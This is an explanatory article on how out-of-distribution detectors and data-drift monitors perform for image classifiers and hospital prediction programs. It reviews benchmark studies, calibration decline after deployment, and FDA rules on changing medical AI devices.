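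The study tested nine detection methods on 13 networks. The table gives the average AUROC for five of the methods. The last column compares pictures of new categories with sketches of familiar ones, and a good detector should rate the new categories as less familiar.

| Score | New categories, older test | New categories, *ImageNet-OOD* | New categories against familiar sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
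| Largest softmax share | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.464 |
| Highest raw score | 0.879 | 0.805 | 0.410 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.799 | 0.399 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.760 | 0.648 | 0.307 |
| ASH-B, which discards most internal features | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.418 |

On the older test, ASH-B beat the softmax share by 5.5 points. On the new test, it did slightly worse than the softmax share, and the best of the nine methods gained less than one point. Every value in the last column is below 0.5, so the detectors rejected a sketch of something familiar more often than a photograph of something new. A pedestrian detector with this tendency might reject a person in fog and accept a mannequin in clear light.

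A milder change had a similar effect. A network was almost 100% confident that a photograph showed an ostrich, and still 98% confident after the researchers zoomed in on the bird. By the energy score, the original photograph looked more familiar than 99% of the pictures of new categories, but the zoomed one looked more familiar than only 83.7%. By two newer methods, the zoomed photograph looked more familiar than only about 61%.

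The researchers also ran the detectors on networks with random weights. These networks had learned nothing, so no data was familiar to them and every result should have been close to chance. Instead, the detectors tended to rate blurred pictures as unfamiliar and noisy ones as familiar, so they were responding to the images themselves and not to anything the networks had learned.

People who build detectors can reply that a change in appearance is worth flagging because it often causes errors. *ImageNet-OOD* tests this by requiring detectors to flag every picture that the network gets wrong, for whatever reason. The oldest method, which uses the plain softmax share, came first in all five comparisons. The method that uses the highest raw score did worse mainly because it accepted more of the familiar pictures that the network had mislabelled.

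### Red ink and black ink

*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports another pattern in what detectors miss. The name comes from a psychology experiment in which people counted passes between basketball players in white shirts. Many failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit walking through the game.

Anthony and colleagues tested 40 detection methods on seven benchmarks. For one benchmark, they trained networks to classify skin lesions using only photographs without ink marks, rulers or colour charts, then checked whether detectors would flag photographs that contained them. Detectors using the Mahalanobis distance had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black ink, even though lesions are reddish and black ink differs more from the training photographs.

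To rule out other differences between the photographs, the researchers recoloured the red charts black and the black charts the colour of skin lesions. Most methods still did worse on charts whose colour differed from the lesions. Across the real ink marks and charts, feature-based methods lost an average of 7.1 points of AUROC when the colour differed, compared with 1.5 points for confidence-based methods.

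They found the same effect on chest X-rays. They trained networks to recognise enlarged hearts, which appear bright, and added squares covering 1% of the image. Detection was about 6% worse for dark squares than for bright ones. When they darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new networks, detection was instead about 4% worse for bright squares. Whether dark or bright squares are easier to detect therefore depends partly on which features the classifier has learned to use.

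One likely reason is that the Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to features that normally vary a lot. Colour varies widely among skin lesions, so even an extreme colour adds little to the distance. Removing the five combinations of features most sensitive to colour narrowed the gap for several methods, but the researchers needed photographs of the colour charts, which are themselves outliers, to find those combinations. Varying the colours during training gave mixed results.

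The missed photographs mattered because the skin classifier's accuracy was about 20 points lower on photographs with purple ink and 9 points lower on those with black ink. The study left out CLIP and similar models because they had probably trained on these public photographs, so it can't show whether much broader training removes the effect.

### Errors in the tests, and a change to the training

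Some of the poor results come from flawed tests. In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, Wu, He and colleagues (2025) checked a widely used set of 1,852 pictures that were supposed to contain none of the objects a detector had learned, and found familiar objects, such as cars, in 104 of them. About 13% of the objects that detectors found in the set belonged to familiar categories, so a detector that correctly located a car was marked wrong.

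These mistakes raised the reported share of missed outliers by about 6 percentage points for a detector of street scenes and 10 for one of everyday objects. The opposite error was also common. About 17% of the street pictures meant to contain only familiar objects contained at least one unfamiliar object. These figures are estimates because Wu and colleagues used another trained model to find the errors.

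They conclude that detectors work better than their published scores indicate, but that improving the scores alone will bring only small gains. They propose changing what the object detector learns instead. They collected about 2,000 pictures of things that resemble the familiar categories but don't belong to them, and continued training the object detector with those things treated as background. It learned not to draw boxes around them. The table shows how many false boxes a YOLO street-scene detector drew on two new sets of 1,000 pictures each. The added filter compares each object's features with the nearest training examples.

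| Version of the detector | False boxes, objects similar to the familiar ones | False boxes, very different objects |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 701 | 666 |
| Original with a filter | 363 | 371 |
| Retrained | 133 | 85 |
| Retrained with a filter | 80 | 47 |

Retraining and filtering together removed about 91% of the false boxes. This is the most promising result for the mannequin problem, because the method needs only examples of roughly the right kind. The detector's average precision on familiar objects fell by about one percentage point, but that average covers every category, and a detector that has learned to reject things that look like people may also miss some people. A car maker would have to measure the miss rate for pedestrians separately, including those in unusual clothes or postures.

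### Comparing one batch with another

A change that is too small to detect in one X-ray can be easy to detect across 200. Suppose a new scanner makes images brighter by half of their normal standard deviation. Many images from the old scanner were at least that bright, so a single bright image is weak evidence of a change. But the average brightness of 200 images normally varies by only 1/√200, or about 0.07, of a standard deviation, and the new scanner would shift it by about seven times that much. Averages are much less useful for detecting a single unusual input. One mannequin among 10,000 pictures hardly changes any average, so monitoring averages for drift can't replace checking individual inputs.

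Drift monitors compare a program's inputs or outputs between two periods, so they don't require data on which patients turned out to be ill. Comparing averages is the simplest method, but it misses some changes. If two old images have brightness 4 and 6 and two new ones have 0 and 10, both pairs average 5. Averaging the squares of these values shows the difference, giving 26 for the old pair and 50 for the new one.

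Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) extends this idea. It converts each input x into a long list of such transformed values, written φ(x), averages the lists within each batch, and measures how far apart the two averages are:

MMD² = squared distance between (average of φ over the old batch) and (average of φ over the new batch)

If the list contains only the value and its square, the example gives 0² + 24² = 576. Practical versions use far more entries, chosen so that almost any difference between the batches affects at least one of them.

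The discrepancy is never exactly zero, because two batches from the same hospital also differ by chance. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) used shuffling to decide when a discrepancy was large enough to raise an alarm. They mixed 200 old X-rays with 200 new ones, divided the 400 at random into two groups, and calculated the discrepancy again. After 999 shuffles, they counted how many gave a discrepancy at least as large as the original. If 12 did, the chance of so large a difference without any real change is about (1 + 12) ÷ 1,000, or 1.3%, and a monitor with a 5% limit raises an alarm. At that limit, a hospital that ran the test every day would get about 18 false alarms a year if nothing changed.

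### Changes that do no harm

An alarm of this kind means that two batches differ, which may or may not affect the program's results. Badea and colleagues ran an experiment with differences that could not affect the results. The last layer of each of their two X-ray programs calculates scores as weighted sums of internal features. If a score is feature A minus feature B, for example, adding 5 to both leaves it unchanged. The researchers shifted the features of 2,000 X-rays in directions that leave the scores unchanged, by three different amounts in each program.

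The outputs stayed the same to at least 13 decimal places. A monitor on the internal features raised an alarm all six times, while a monitor on the outputs never did. The first monitor correctly detected a change, but a hospital would have gained nothing by switching the program off in response.

The researchers then altered the X-rays themselves in 30 ways, such as blurring, rotating or darkening them by different amounts. The feature monitor detected the change in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. The researchers measured harm with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true label, so higher is worse. They tried to predict without labels how much each alteration would worsen this score.

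The shift in the average output probability predicted this with a typical error of 0.0068, compared with 0.0148 for assuming the average harm seen with other alterations. The feature monitor's readings did no better than that assumption. The ranking of the signals reversed for the loss in AUROC, which the feature monitor's readings predicted best. A hospital therefore has to decide which kind of error it cares about before it chooses what to monitor.

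The alterations were artificial. Both programs also had AUROCs on this collection of X-rays (0.733 and 0.714) below the 0.75 minimum the researchers had set in advance, and the researchers reported keeping them anyway. Two other programs that met the minimum gave the same result in the zero-harm experiment, so weak programs are unlikely to have caused it.

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore and colleagues, 2024) studied a real change, the arrival of COVID-19 in hospital chest X-rays. Monitoring the data could detect a change that did not show up in the program's overall performance, so performance is a poor guide to whether the inputs have drifted. Kore and colleagues see this as a reason to monitor the data as well as the results. They also found that detection depends heavily on the number of images and on which patients are in them. Together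 with the zero-harm experiment, the study suggests that a data alarm should prompt someone to investigate and check some diagnoses before changing the program.

A small change to the input can also make a model fail. In *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence*, Ong, Struyven and colleagues (2026) exported one eye scan in three file formats, which changed the pixels slightly. A program that outlines the layers of the eye did so correctly only on the first version. A monitor that compares average brightness might not detect this kind of format change.

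### Four hospital programs after release

Experiments with altered images cannot show how often deployed programs go wrong. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four programs in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody retrained them or changed their thresholds. The table compares their performance in tests before release, in the first six months of use, and afterwards.

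| Program | AUROC: before, first six months, later | Calibration slope: before, first six months, later | Usual wait for the true outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients getting worse on the ward | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 1 to 3 days |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 3 to 14 days |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | 2 to 8 weeks |
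| Risk after a scan | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 7 to 30 days |

Calibration is how well predicted probabilities match what happens. The slope comes from fitting a line to the log-odds, which are the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not:

true log-odds = intercept + slope × predicted log-odds

A perfectly calibrated program has a calibration intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. In later use, the sepsis program had an intercept of −0.41 and a slope of 0.69. If both values describe the same calibration line, a predicted risk of 90% corresponded to a true risk of about 75%, and a predicted risk of 50% to about 40%.

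In the first six months, the AUROC of the ward and sepsis programs fell by only 0.01, while the slope fell by 0.13. A hospital that tracked only AUROC would have noticed the problem late. The pattern was less clear for the scan program, whose AUROC fell by 0.03 in the same period.

Kopanitsa also looked for early signs that don't require knowing the outcome. Missing inputs, such as laboratory values that had not arrived when the program ran, were associated with worse calibration in all four programs, and late data in three. Changes in patients' age and other characteristics were only weakly related to calibration. A hospital can count missing fields the same day, but it may wait weeks to learn whether a diagnosis was right. For programs that use patient records, counting missing fields may therefore give a more practical warning than comparing distributions, and it takes almost no effort.

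The evidence comes from four unnamed programs in one organisation, and the associations do not prove that missing data caused the decline. Part of the drift could also come from programs working well. If a program warns doctors that a patient is at high risk and they prevent the crisis, the record shows a high predicted risk and no bad outcome, so a useful program can look as if it exaggerates the risk. Kopanitsa notes that using a program can influence the recorded outcomes, but this study was not designed to measure that effect.

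### Retraining and the US rules

Once a hospital confirms a harmful change, someone has to repair the program. Ong and colleagues' program outlined the choroid, a layer of blood vessels at the back of the eye. It worked on healthy eyes but did much worse on eyes with macular degeneration, and in one scan it mistook a swelling for the choroid. After they retrained it on labelled scans of diseased eyes, its outline in that scan closely matched one drawn by hand. The team also has to check that the new version still works on healthy eyes. Ong and colleagues say that medical researchers have little systematic knowledge of how many new scans such a repair needs or when to begin one.

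In the United States, makers of medical software also need to consider whether a repair requires new permission. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, published final guidance on predetermined change control plans in December 2024. In its original application, a maker can list the changes it expects to make, explain how it will develop and test each one, and assess the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application.

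After a device is released, its maker must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries it may have caused or contributed to, usually within 30 days. The maker must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they happened again. These rules work best when someone can notice an event. A sepsis program's predictions may gradually become less accurate without causing a noticeable event, even if only 75% of the patients it gives a 90% chance of sepsis turn out to have it.

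Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 dealt more directly with gradual decline. It encouraged makers of AI devices to plan how they would monitor performance after release and respond to changes in the data. Unlike the reporting rules, FDA guidance does not bind makers. In September 2025, the agency asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in everyday use, including how to detect drift, which suggests that it had not settled on a method.

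According to Kopanitsa, existing frameworks cover the evidence needed before release better than they cover how a hospital should detect a decline in performance when true outcomes arrive late. A change control plan can help with changes a maker expects, such as a new model of eye scanner, but it can't describe in advance how to retrain a program for a disease nobody has seen.
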